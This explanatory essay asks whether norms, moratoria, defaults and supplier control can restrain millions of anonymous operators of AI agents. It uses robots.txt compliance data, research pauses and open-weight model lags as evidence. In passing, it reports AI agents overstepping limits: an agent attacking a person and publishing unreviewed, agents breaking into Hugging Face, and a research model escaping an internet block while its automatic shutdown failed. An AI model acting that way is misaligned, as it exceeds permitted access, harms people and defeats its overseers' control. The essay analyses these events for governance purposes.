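People can follow a norm of restraint without meeting, voting or having anyone organise it, but something has to keep it in force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that people follow a norm only if they expect others to follow it too. The encyclopedia's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* adds that social sanctions keep norms in place. A norm is therefore most secure when people know it applies to them, others can see them break it, and they lose something by breaking it.

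### What two norms require people to know

The rule that the tallest person decides suits a group whose members can see one another, because they would notice if somebody shorter went ahead. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the rule offers no protection if the tallest person's judgment is biased.

Strangers can't tell which of them is tallest, but they could leave the choice to chance. Suppose each of a million users makes a private random draw with a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a decider, and those not chosen abstain. On average there is one decider, but there is none 37% of the time and more than one 26% of the time. In the bell-curve model, a harmful initiative with a value of −1 then goes ahead 15% of the time, about as often as under the tallest-decides rule. A good one with a value of +1 goes ahead 57% of the time, compared with 84% under that rule.

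An arbitrary rule can thus work among anonymous users if they accept many missed opportunities and know roughly how many users there are. If there are ten times as many users as they think, the harmful initiative goes ahead 80% of the time. No one could catch a user who kept drawing numbers until they won, either.

The existing-institutions norm, under which people should defer to laws or customs that already restrain lone action, requires much less knowledge of other people. For example, MJ Rathbun's operator would not have needed to know of any other agent owner to respect matplotlib's custom of reserving some tasks for human contributors. The operator would only have needed to learn that the custom existed and covered what the agent was doing.

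The norm also applies only if universal deference to the institution would lift the curse. Users have to judge whether it would, and it may not. Bostrom and colleagues note that where no international law applies, deferring to national laws recreates the problem among nations, because the nation most favourable to the initiative is the most likely to allow it. Deferring to national laws still helps, because there are far fewer governments than users. If twenty naive governments each decide whether to allow an initiative with a value of −2, the chance that at least one does so is 37%, whereas a million naive users would almost certainly include someone who goes ahead. But governments can restrain users only if users obey them, and a user can run an agent on a rented server in another country.

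An institution can also be biased, and deferring to it then spreads its bias to everyone. But Bostrom and colleagues expect the norm of deference to be accepted fairly easily, because people often already support existing institutions.

### An agreement among journals

Scientific journals provide an example of such a norm in a small group. In 2001 and 2002, researchers published two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons. One described a modified mousepox virus that overcame genetic resistance to the disease, and the other described the construction of infectious poliovirus without a natural template. In 2003 a group of journals agreed to screen submitted papers for information that is especially easy to misuse, and to seek outside advice before publishing such papers. The agreement had no legal force, but Bostrom and colleagues think that complying with it may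 have helped lift the curse.

The conditions favoured restraint. The editors had made the agreement themselves, so they knew it applied to them. A journal that published a dangerous paper would have its name on the paper, and other scientists could complain. The agreement also left the decision to the journals, which are far fewer than the scientists who write for them. But it bound only the journals that had joined. An author whose paper they refused could try another journal or put the paper online, so even under these conditions the norm made a harmful publication less likely without ruling it out.

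### Why large groups find it harder

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups tend to provide too little of any good that benefits all their members. Each member who contributes bears the full burden of doing so but receives only a small share of the benefit.

Restraint can be such a good. In the example of the careless emails, each sender saves $10 worth of time a week and causes a $30 cost. Suppose all the users share that cost equally. With two users, one who stops loses $10 and gets $15 back, so even a selfish person gains by stopping. With five users, the person gets back $6, and with ten million, three ten-thousandths of a cent. Yet all ten million would be better off if everyone stopped, since each would lose $10 and gain $30.

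Enforcing the norm also invites free-riding, because someone who tracks down and rebukes a careless user does all the work while everyone benefits. In a small group, people may do this anyway because they know each other and will meet again. Olson concluded that large groups need coercion or a separate reward for those who contribute.

His argument concerns self-interested people. Altruistic users would stop the emails without any pressure, but they might still misjudge an initiative's value. Even an altruistic group therefore needs somebody to notice and correct its members' mistakes, although the members would be more willing to help with this monitoring.

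The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that groups often do better than such theories predict. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) reports that people overuse a shared resource less when they can talk to each other, even though nothing binds them to what they say. Large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world also cast doubt on the idea that governments always manage resources better than the people who use them.

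The successful groups tend to share certain features. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists clear boundaries first, meaning that everyone knows where the fishery or irrigation system ends and which households may use it. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Monitors check the condition of the resource and the behaviour of its users.

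Owners of AI agents have no such boundary, since anyone can download the software and join. Monitoring is also patchy. When a farmer takes water out of turn, the neighbour whose field goes dry has a good idea who took it, but Shambaugh could not trace the owner of the agent that attacked him. Ostrom's findings weaken the claim that self-interest makes restraint impossible, but they give little reason to expect restraint from people whom nobody can list or watch.

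### Letters to 600,000 households

Strangers can influence one another without monitors or penalties, however. Opower, an American company, sent letters comparing a household's energy use with that of 100 neighbours with homes of similar size and the same type of heating. The households didn't need to know who these neighbours were. By 2012, 6.2 million households were receiving the letters, according to *Opower*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL.

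Allcott (2011), in *Social norms and energy conservation*, analysed randomised trials covering 600,000 households, some of which received letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. The letters reduced energy use by an average of 2.0%, about as much as a short-run electricity price rise of 11 to 20%. In a pilot with 80,000 households in Minnesota, the effect of quarterly letters faded between letters. The letters also contained advice on saving energy and money, so the comparison with neighbours may not account for the whole effect.

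A supplier could send its users similar messages about how much autonomy others grant their agents. If 10 million users were causing $200 million of net harm a week, a 2% reduction would save $4 million a week, a good return on a few lines of text. But persuading 2% of users to abstain would barely reduce the chance of an initiative that needs only one person. If 2% of a million naive actors abstained, the chance that somebody carries out an initiative with a value of −5 would fall from about 25% to 24.5%.

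Such messages can also backfire. In 2007 the psychologist Wesley Schultz and colleagues reported that, in a smaller experiment in California, households used more energy after learning that they had been using less than their neighbours. Adding a smiling face to show approval prevented this. Users who had never switched off Claude Code's permission requests might react the same way if they learned that 62% of users had done so, unless the message also praised their caution.

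Opower could also reach every household through the utilities' customer lists, but nobody has a list of the people who download software and run it themselves.

### A convention for web robots

The longest test of a norm among operators of automated programs began in the early 1990s. Web robots, also called crawlers or bots, are programs that fetch web pages automatically, often by following links. Search engines use them to find out what is on the web. In 1993 and 1994 some robots overloaded servers with rapid requests, downloaded the same files repeatedly, or triggered programs they should not have, including ones that recorded votes.

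Martijn Koster, a software engineer at the British company Nexor, proposed a standard for robots in *Important* (Koster, 1994), a message to a mailing list about the web. He announced a page with the proposed standard, codes of practice and a list of all known robots. Under the standard, the owner of a website would put a text file called robots.txt on the server, listing the parts of the site that particular robots, or all robots, should not visit.

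On 30 June 1994, most robot authors reached a consensus on the text of *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (Web Robots Pages, 1994), which states that the convention is "not enforced by anybody". Three days later, Koster reported that most robots in operation already followed the convention or soon would.

Robot authors could easily meet all the conditions for a norm. They discussed the rules on their own mailing list, so they knew the rules applied to them. Server logs recorded which robots had visited. Koster (1995) wrote in *Robots in the Web* that the public list of robots put "a certain community pressure" on their behaviour, and that there had recently been fewer incidents. The Web Robots Pages even listed visitors that had not identified themselves, one with the comment "rapid fire... sigh".

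In 1995, when a few programs already let ordinary people run their own robots, Koster thought the most dangerous thing about these programs was "the sheer number of possible users". He expected some people to use them sensibly and others to abuse them "through ignorance or arrogance". He believed that nobody should distribute such robots to end users. He and others had persuaded at least some authors to cancel their releases, which was possible only because there were so few authors.

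A year later, Abzug (1996) told another mailing list that there were dozens of publicly announced robots, that new ones appeared far too often to track, and that it was hard to tell a robot from a fast browser. He considered a voluntary convention better than nothing.

### Many robots, few names

By June 2026, bots were making 57.5% of requests for web pages, according to figures from the internet company Cloudflare (Fortune, 2026). The convention had become a formal internet standard in 2022, but compliance was still voluntary.

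In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested how well bots complied with robots.txt. They made the file on a busy university website stricter every two weeks. The first version asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, which Koster had described in 1996 as accepted practice. Compliance averaged 62%. It fell to 31% when the file restricted most bots to one part of the site, and to 26% when it banned most of them from all pages.

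The averages hide very large differences between bots. This table shows how some of them responded to the total ban. The last column gives the share of each bot's requests that were for robots.txt, the only file it was still allowed to read.

| Bot or tool | Source | Promise to obey robots.txt | Compliance with total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% |
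| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 3% |
| Headless Chrome | Open-source tool | Unknown | 1% |
| Python-requests | Open-source tool | Unknown | 1% |

Kim and colleagues give individual results for 28 bots and tools, 18 of which came with a promise to obey the file. Eleven of those 18 complied at least 90% of the time, while none of the ten without a promise reached 40%. A public promise from a named organisation was therefore a fairly good sign of restraint, though far from a guarantee.

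The last two rows most closely match people running their own agents, because anyone can use these tools without giving a name. The tools don't check robots.txt unless the user adds that step, and many users may never have heard of the convention, so the very poor results don't prove that anonymous people are less considerate. Anonymity can also make known operators look worse than they are, because a bot can pretend to be another company's. Kim and colleagues found signs that impostors committed some of the breaches attributed to bots that usually comply.

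### Who counts as a robot?

Compliance with robots.txt seems to have worsened since 2024. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) found that the share of AI bots' requests that bypassed it rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reported that the share reached 30% by the end of 2025, with ChatGPT the highest at 42%. TollBit sells tools for charging bots, so it has an interest in showing that robots.txt fails. It also counts every visit to a forbidden page as a bypass, whether or not the bot's operator had agreed to follow robots.txt.

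TollBit's figures for the first half of 2026 use a different measure from its earlier ones, so they don't show whether things have improved. PPC Land (2026) reports that about 15% of the AI page fetchers TollBit identified had reached forbidden pages on European websites. A page fetcher is a bot that opens a page when somebody asks a chatbot a question. ChatGPT's fetcher reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that prohibited it.

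In December 2025 OpenAI, a well-known operator, withdrew its commitment to follow robots.txt with this fetcher. It now openly tells website owners that the rules "may not apply" because a user initiated the visit. Perplexity takes the same view of its own fetcher, and Google's documentation also puts similar bots outside the convention. Anthropic, by contrast, promises that all its bots will respect the file.

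OpenAI's position has some merit. The convention never covered ordinary browsers, because a person operates them, and a fetcher does roughly what the person would otherwise have done by hand. But Koster's 1995 warning was about robots acting for individual users, so he thought that they could cause harm too. Because the companies disagree about whom the norm covers, users are unlikely to know whether it applies to them.

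The companies' motives had also changed. Search engines used to send websites visitors in return for crawling their pages. TollBit found that 100 visits by Google's bot still led to 312 human visitors in the second quarter of 2025, down from 454 a year earlier. AI applications made an average of 135 visits for each human visitor they sent. Website owners therefore had more reason to ban AI bots, while AI companies had a strong reason to keep fetching pages. Compliance might have fallen even if the number of operators had stayed the same.

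### From requests to barriers

Website owners responded by blocking bots instead of asking them to stay away. TollBit reported that the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots rose 336% within a year. Some of these sites now send bots to a page that requires payment.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, has automated some of this. Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that from 15 September 2026 the company would, by default on newly added sites, block AI agents and bots that collect training data from pages with advertisements. Bots can earn a "Verified" status by identifying themselves honestly and not abusing their access. They can lose it by ignoring a site owner's wishes about how they may reuse content, so breaking the rules now has consequences across a large part of the web.

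This works only for bots that Cloudflare can recognise. TollBit found that agents built into browsers such as Perplexity's Comet look exactly like human visitors in a site's logs. Comet appears to fetch pages from the user's computer, so its requests come from an ordinary home connection. Blocking every suspicious visitor would also keep out innocent people. Lee and Becker concede that their system may not extend beyond users "who can afford to be identifiable", and that small sources of traffic need privacy.

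### From web robots to personal agents

The decline of robots.txt is limited evidence about the effect of the number of actors, because commercial incentives changed at the same time. The university experiment is a better comparison, since all the bots faced the same file during the same weeks. It suggests that restraint depends heavily on whether a known organisation has taken responsibility for the software.

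The robots.txt case is more encouraging for people who use a supplier's agent than for those who run their own. Someone who asks Claude to look something up may never have heard of robots.txt, but will still follow the convention if Anthropic keeps its promise. A supplier can also abandon a convention on behalf of millions of people, as OpenAI did. Either way, the users' willingness to show restraint hardly matters, because the supplier makes the decision. People who run their own agents can change the settings, and there are too many of them for anyone to persuade individually, the way Koster could persuade a few dozen robot authors.

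The harm is often different as well. Most of the damage from web robots grows with the number of requests, so a convention is useful even if only most operators follow it. It would do much less to prevent an initiative that one person can carry out alone. Suppose a million users could each carry out an initiative with a value of −4, and only 3.3% of them (the share of breaches TollBit found in late 2024) ignored the norm and followed their own opinions. The chance that somebody went ahead would still be about 65%.

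## Can a moratorium bind people nobody can list?

A moratorium is less demanding than a permanent norm because people only have to wait. Nobody has to estimate how many others there are or what they think, and the group gains time to learn more. If research during the halt halves the typical error, an actor is no more likely to misjudge an initiative with a value of −3 as beneficial than they previously were to misjudge one with a value of −6. The chance that at least one of a million naive actors goes ahead with the −3 initiative then falls from near-certainty to about 0.1%.

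A moratorium has to hold until the research is done. Suppose a single breach does all the damage, and each person has the same small, independent chance of breaking a year-long moratorium. To have a 90% chance that nobody in a group of 39 breaks it, each person's chance can be at most about 1 in 370. In a group of 10 million, it can be at most about 1 in 95 million.

### Scientists who knew one another

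In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The first kind could have given bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the second would have put animal virus genes into bacteria. Bostrom and colleagues cite this moratorium as a success. It held until February 1975, when about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on safety rules for resuming most of the work.

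Only 11 people signed the letter, but it was meant for the whole field. The field was still small, and few laboratories could do the experiments. A scientist who did one in secret could not have published it without revealing the breach. The wait was also short, and Berg's group had proposed the meeting in the letter, so everyone knew roughly when and how the question would be settled.

The influenza pause of 2012 had similar advantages. Two laboratories, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. It did not cover publication, and both studies appeared in journals during it. The work requires specially secured laboratories, so funders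 and safety inspectors had a good chance of noticing a breach.

On 23 January 2013, 40 flu researchers declared the pause over, except in countries that had not yet settled their rules. The people who ended it were largely those who wanted to resume the work. Armstrong criticises flu researchers for answering concerns about such work with reviews done internally or by colleagues with similar priorities. The US government was evidently not satisfied either. It stopped funding a broader range of such experiments in October 2014 and did not resume until December 2017. Being like-minded helped the researchers agree on a halt, but it also let them end it without convincing their critics.

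### Deciding alone that the wait is over

Disapproval of editing human embryos was at least as widespread, but it had to restrain far more people. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit concluded that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with using edited embryos to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. Many scientists treated this as a moratorium. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV.

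Nobody could have listed everyone capable of this. The editing tools were cheap, and fertility clinics around the world had most of the other skills. Several American scientists knew or suspected what He was doing, but none raised a public alarm. After the birth, a journalist found the project in a Chinese registry of clinical trials and broke the news. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, which may deter others but could not undo the edits.

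The summit's wording may have contributed to the problem. If a halt lasts until an activity is safe enough, and nobody is assigned to decide when that is, each person has to judge it alone. The person with the most favourable estimate then resumes first, so the unilateralist's curse also affects the decision to end the halt. He Jiankui had even drawn up his own ethical principles for editing embryos. Berg's letter avoided this problem by leaving the decision about when to resume to a meeting.

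Even a complete list of actors can go out of date. Until the late 1970s, Bostrom and colleagues write, only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Then staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced together the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than good. An agreement among the four governments would not have covered the magazine.

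### Asking AI companies to stop

The best-known call for an AI moratorium was addressed to a small, identifiable group, and it failed. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on technological risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. Only a handful of companies were close to training such a system, and none adopted the pause. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company less than four months later.

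Berg and his colleagues asked others to join them in a halt, while most of the 30,000 signatories were asking someone else to stop. The number of signatures matters less than whether the signatories include the people who would have to stop. AI companies carried on after an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which had more than 50,000 signatures according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

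*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for how AI developers could halt together, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The bigger obstacles to a pause are that a company that stops alone may fall behind its rivals, and that it can always argue that the capabilities it has found are not yet dangerous enough.

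On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to stop yet. The statement had 1,224 signatures a day later, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, which also quotes an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Anonymous signatories can strengthen a request, but nobody could enforce a promise they made.

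The companies have so far halted training separately. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one stage of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold. Anthropic argued at about the same time that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents this delay as a voluntary step towards a higher standard of safety.

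The most extensive halt began after 20 September, when one of OpenAI's research models got around a block on internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools, until it had tested its repairs. Training resumed on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

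One company halting its own work is about the easiest kind of moratorium, but the incident that led to this one shows that even then stopping takes some preparation. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes of the escape, and somebody acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until a person stopped it. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

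Competitors who agree to halt or slow down together may also be breaking antitrust law. TechSpot reports that support for Amodei's September call for a slowdown had already helped trigger a lawsuit. This puts a small, known group at a disadvantage, since nobody is likely to sue ordinary users for agreeing to be careful with their agents.

None of these calls asks users to stop anything. A Chinese news report, 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), notes that ChatGPT and OpenAI's public API kept running throughout the September halt. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to make users secure the systems they control, but it does not call for users to halt. There is therefore no direct evidence of how users would respond to a moratorium.

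### What a halt on users would need

The earlier cases still suggest which conditions matter.

| Halt | Who had to stop | Could anyone list them? | Who could notice a breach? | What ended it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A few laboratories | Yes | Colleagues, journals, funders | A conference agreed on rules |
| H5N1, 2012–13 | 39 signatories and their laboratories | Yes | Funders, inspectors | Researchers declared it over |
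| Embryo editing, from 2015 | Anyone with the skills and a clinic | No | Collaborators, clinic staff | One scientist ignored it |
| AI training, 2023 | A handful of companies | Yes | Their own staff | It never began |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | One company | Yes | Its own monitors and staff | Its repairs passed its tests |
| Users' agents (hypothetical) | Millions of users | No | Often nobody | Nobody has the job of deciding |

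Suppose somebody proposed a three-month moratorium on agents publishing anything their owners had not read. Users would first have to hear about it. Meta could tell everyone with a Muse account, but not the people who run OpenClaw on their own computers. Users would also have to know what counts as publishing. A blog post clearly does, but a comment on somebody's code might not. MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent to respond to such comments without asking, could have believed the moratorium covered only the blog.

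Detecting a breach would be harder still, because inspectors cannot tell from a published text whether its owner read it first. The lower the chance of detection, the larger the fine needed to deter people. Suppose a selfish user saves $10 worth of time a week by ignoring the halt. If inspectors catch one offender in ten each week, a fine of just over $100 is enough to outweigh the saving on average. If they catch one in 100,000, the fine has to exceed $1 million, which few courts would impose on someone for publishing a blog post without reading it.

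The end of the moratorium is the easiest part to get right. The proposer can set a date or name a body that will announce when the conditions for resuming are met. Users then don't have to judge for themselves whether it is safe to resume, and they know that they are only postponing a benefit. But if the evidence isn't ready by a fixed date, either the proposer asks for an extension or millions of people resume at once.

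### Stopping a service and stopping a download

A company that hosts an AI service can impose a halt without asking users to comply. If Meta switched off Muse for a month, every user's agent would stop at once, whether or not the user agreed. Such a halt would bind millions of anonymous users, but it is hardly a remedy they apply themselves, because the company makes the decision.

A moratorium can also be narrower than a complete shutdown. A supplier might switch off one permission, such as publishing without approval, and leave the rest of the agent working. Armstrong considers a new technology low-risk if its manufacturer can quickly control any problem that arises, and many hosted agents nearly meet this condition.

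A moratorium is harder to enforce on software that people have already downloaded. The OpenClaw project can release a version without the permission, but owners can keep the old version or change the new one. Many of these agents still depend on a commercial model, whose supplier can refuse their requests. This works only if other suppliers do the same, since an operator like MJ Rathbun's can switch to another company's model. If the agent uses an open-weight model on its owner's computer, no supplier can refuse its requests, and deleting the original file from a website doesn't remove the copies.

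Supporters of a slower pace may not be trying to close this gap. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Amodei estimates that leading American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, some of which anyone can download. Halting some ability of American hosted models might therefore delay people from running something similar themselves by a year at most.

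A halt on hosted services could also push some users towards software that nobody can stop. If Muse suspended a popular permission and 1% of its 10 million account holders moved to agents on their own computers, Meta could no longer restrict what those 100,000 people did with their agents. They might include a large share of the people most determined to use the permission. A short halt with a clear end date gives them less reason to leave.

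### A signal to people nobody can stop

An unenforceable moratorium can still help by alerting users to a unilateralist situation they might not have noticed. Like a panel's decision, the call for a halt is also evidence about whether the permission is good. Suppose experts call for a halt on 80% of harmful permissions and 10% of good ones. If a user's favourable impression would otherwise be right 75% of the time, the experts' call lowers the chance that the permission is good to 27%, nearly as far as a decision against it by a panel that is right 90% of the time.

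The signal is more convincing when it comes from people who lose something by stopping. Berg and his colleagues worked in the field they asked to slow down, and OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Outsiders may still misread the reason for a halt. In September 2026, around the time Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a safety pause with its rivals, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the reason was a shortage of computing power.

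One objection to a moratorium is that only cautious people will obey it. Suppose a million users are considering an initiative with a value of −3, and a call for a halt persuades everyone whose estimate is below +0.5 and no one else. About 999,770 people comply, but all except 1,350 of the million would have held back anyway. About 230 of those 1,350 have estimates high enough that they ignore the call, so somebody is practically certain to go ahead. The call is more effective against worse initiatives. At a value of −5, it lowers the chance that somebody goes ahead from 25% to about 2%, because errors large enough to push an estimate above +0.5 are so rare. It has no such effect on people who want the harm or gain from it.

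The second part of the objection is that cautious companies lose ground to reckless ones. Amodei calls even a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Most users are not competing with anyone, so a private person who waits three months loses only some convenience. Businesses that use agents to compete with other businesses are closer to Anthropic's position.

But cautious users who stop using the permission also stop learning about it. During the halt, new experience would come only from people who ignored it, and they have little reason to report their accidents. A halt meant to gain time for research therefore needs someone to keep testing under controlled conditions, as OpenAI did with smaller training runs while its largest run was paused.

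## Can the actors be made few or known again?

A supplier that can switch off a permission for all its users can also decide whether to grant it. If suppliers decide, the actors are few and publicly known. The alternative is to leave the decision with millions of users but make them, or their agents, identifiable.

### What a default decides

A supplier can decide for most people without forbidding anything. Every agent comes with some settings already chosen, and people tend to keep them, either because changing them takes effort or because they assume the supplier chose well. In a 2003 online experiment by the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 42% of people said they would donate their organs when they had to opt in, compared with 82% when they had to opt out. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea had found a similar effect with real money in 2001, at a large American company.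 49% of employees joined its retirement plan when they had to sign up, while 86% of later recruits took part when the company enrolled them automatically.

If defaults affected agent permissions as they affect organ donation, switching a permission off by default would cut the number of people who grant it from 8.2 million to 4.2 million out of 10 million. In the careless-email example, where each user does $20 of net harm a week, this would prevent $80 million of harm a week, twenty times as much as a message that persuades 2% of users to stop.

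People are less likely to keep a default when it is a nuisance. Most Claude Code users, for example, had at some point turned off or reduced its approval requests. Keeping that cautious default meant dealing with requests many times a day, unlike organ donation, where people make the choice once.

A default also does little to stop an initiative that needs only one person, because anyone enthusiastic enough to launch it will look for the setting. Suppose an initiative has a value of −3, so that about 1,350 of a million naive actors mistakenly favour it. Even if nine in ten of them never changed the default, 135 would. To stop them, the supplier has to remove the option.

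### Eight suppliers instead of a million users

Few companies supply the underlying models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies. It could track 446 models in June 2026, but eight companies, five of them Chinese, accounted for about 95% of the traffic in the last week of the month.

Suppose eight suppliers separately estimate an initiative's value, and each lets its users carry it out only if its own estimate is above zero. The table compares the chance that at least one supplier allows a harmful initiative with the chance that at least one of a million naive users carries it out if nothing stops them. In the last column, the suppliers' typical error is half as large.

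| True value V* | 1,000,000 users decide | 8 suppliers decide | 8 better-informed suppliers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | practically 100% | 75% | 17% |
| −2 | practically 100% | 17% | 0.03% |
| −3 | practically 100% | 1.1% | practically 0% |

Suppliers should be better informed than individual users, who rarely see an accident. If a permission harms a stranger once in every thousand months of use, a supplier with a million users could learn from about a thousand accidents a month, provided the victims worked out whose agent was responsible and complained.

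Eight companies can also use the remedies that fail among strangers. They can meet, vote, or agree on a halt, subject to antitrust law. They can also raise their thresholds by the right amount, because they know how many of them there are. The best threshold for eight actors is about 1.4. If they all use it, the chance that at least one of them allows an initiative with a value of −1 falls from 75% to about 6%, while an initiative with a value of +1 still goes ahead 97% of the time.

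These figures assume that suppliers want what is best for everyone. A company that earns money from what its agents do may grant a permission it knows is harmful, and it may fear losing customers to a rival if it refuses. Having few actors solves the problem of too many opinions but doesn't remove this conflict of interest.

### The most permissive supplier

Bostrom and colleagues point out that deferring to national laws can recreate the curse among nations. The same can happen among AI suppliers. If seven companies refuse to let agents publish without approval and an eighth allows it, users who want this can switch to the eighth.

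A company that hosts its own model can later change what it lets users do, but a company that publishes an open-weight model can't, because people can download the parameters, keep them and retrain the model to remove its restrictions. One such release returns the decision to everyone able to run the model. Other suppliers' restraint is therefore effective only until an open-weight model matches theirs in capability.

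Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which their makers keep on their own servers. For each major open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had an overall benchmark score at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model is released. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

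Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of 4.4 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where one person can do a great deal of damage. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released.

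If every maker of closed models blocked something that only the newest models can do, they would delay it by roughly three to seven months. The delay would end when another company chose to publish a model that could do it. It could still be worthwhile, for example if software makers used the time to fix flaws that the new models can find.

For many permissions, however, the delay is zero, because people can already download models that send emails or post on a blog without approval. The risk of such permissions comes from how little the user supervises the agent, so stricter suppliers gain no control over them by having more capable models.

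Governments could try to restrict open-weight models directly. Mozilla reports that Washington considered a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government with few ways to regulate these models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer has lost control of a model, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

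Companies that rent out computing power are one plausible chokepoint. The largest open-weight models are too big for an ordinary home computer, so many people run them on these companies' machines, and the companies can refuse to host them. But there are many such companies in many countries, and a user needs only one that is willing.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly one decision can cut off a model's users without their agreement. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's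 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people".

But the order didn't bind other suppliers. On 16 June the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with a licence that permits almost any use. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, quotes Z.ai's response to the withdrawal: "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". According to *Quantitative Analysis*, GLM models' share of OpenRouter's traffic rose from practically zero to 6.7% within two weeks, while Anthropic's fell from 20.7% to 17.6%.

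These figures probably overstate how many people left because of the order. GLM-5.2 was new and cheap and would have attracted users anyway, and OpenRouter makes it unusually easy to change models. Even there, the amount of text that customers sent to Anthropic's models fell by only about 5%, partly because its older models were still available. Most customers stayed with Anthropic even though it had just lost its best product. This inertia helps a strict supplier contain harm that grows with the number of users, since most of them will accept its limits, but it offers little protection against harm that one person could cause after switching to another supplier.

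Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the US government lifted the controls and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. A longer ban would have had a limited effect, because less than five months after the order, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model that scores higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's measure. Open-weight models are further behind in hacking, which was apparently the government's concern. But Anthropic said that other public models could already find the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the order withheld very little from a determined attacker even on the first day.

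### "Good intentions are not a governance system"

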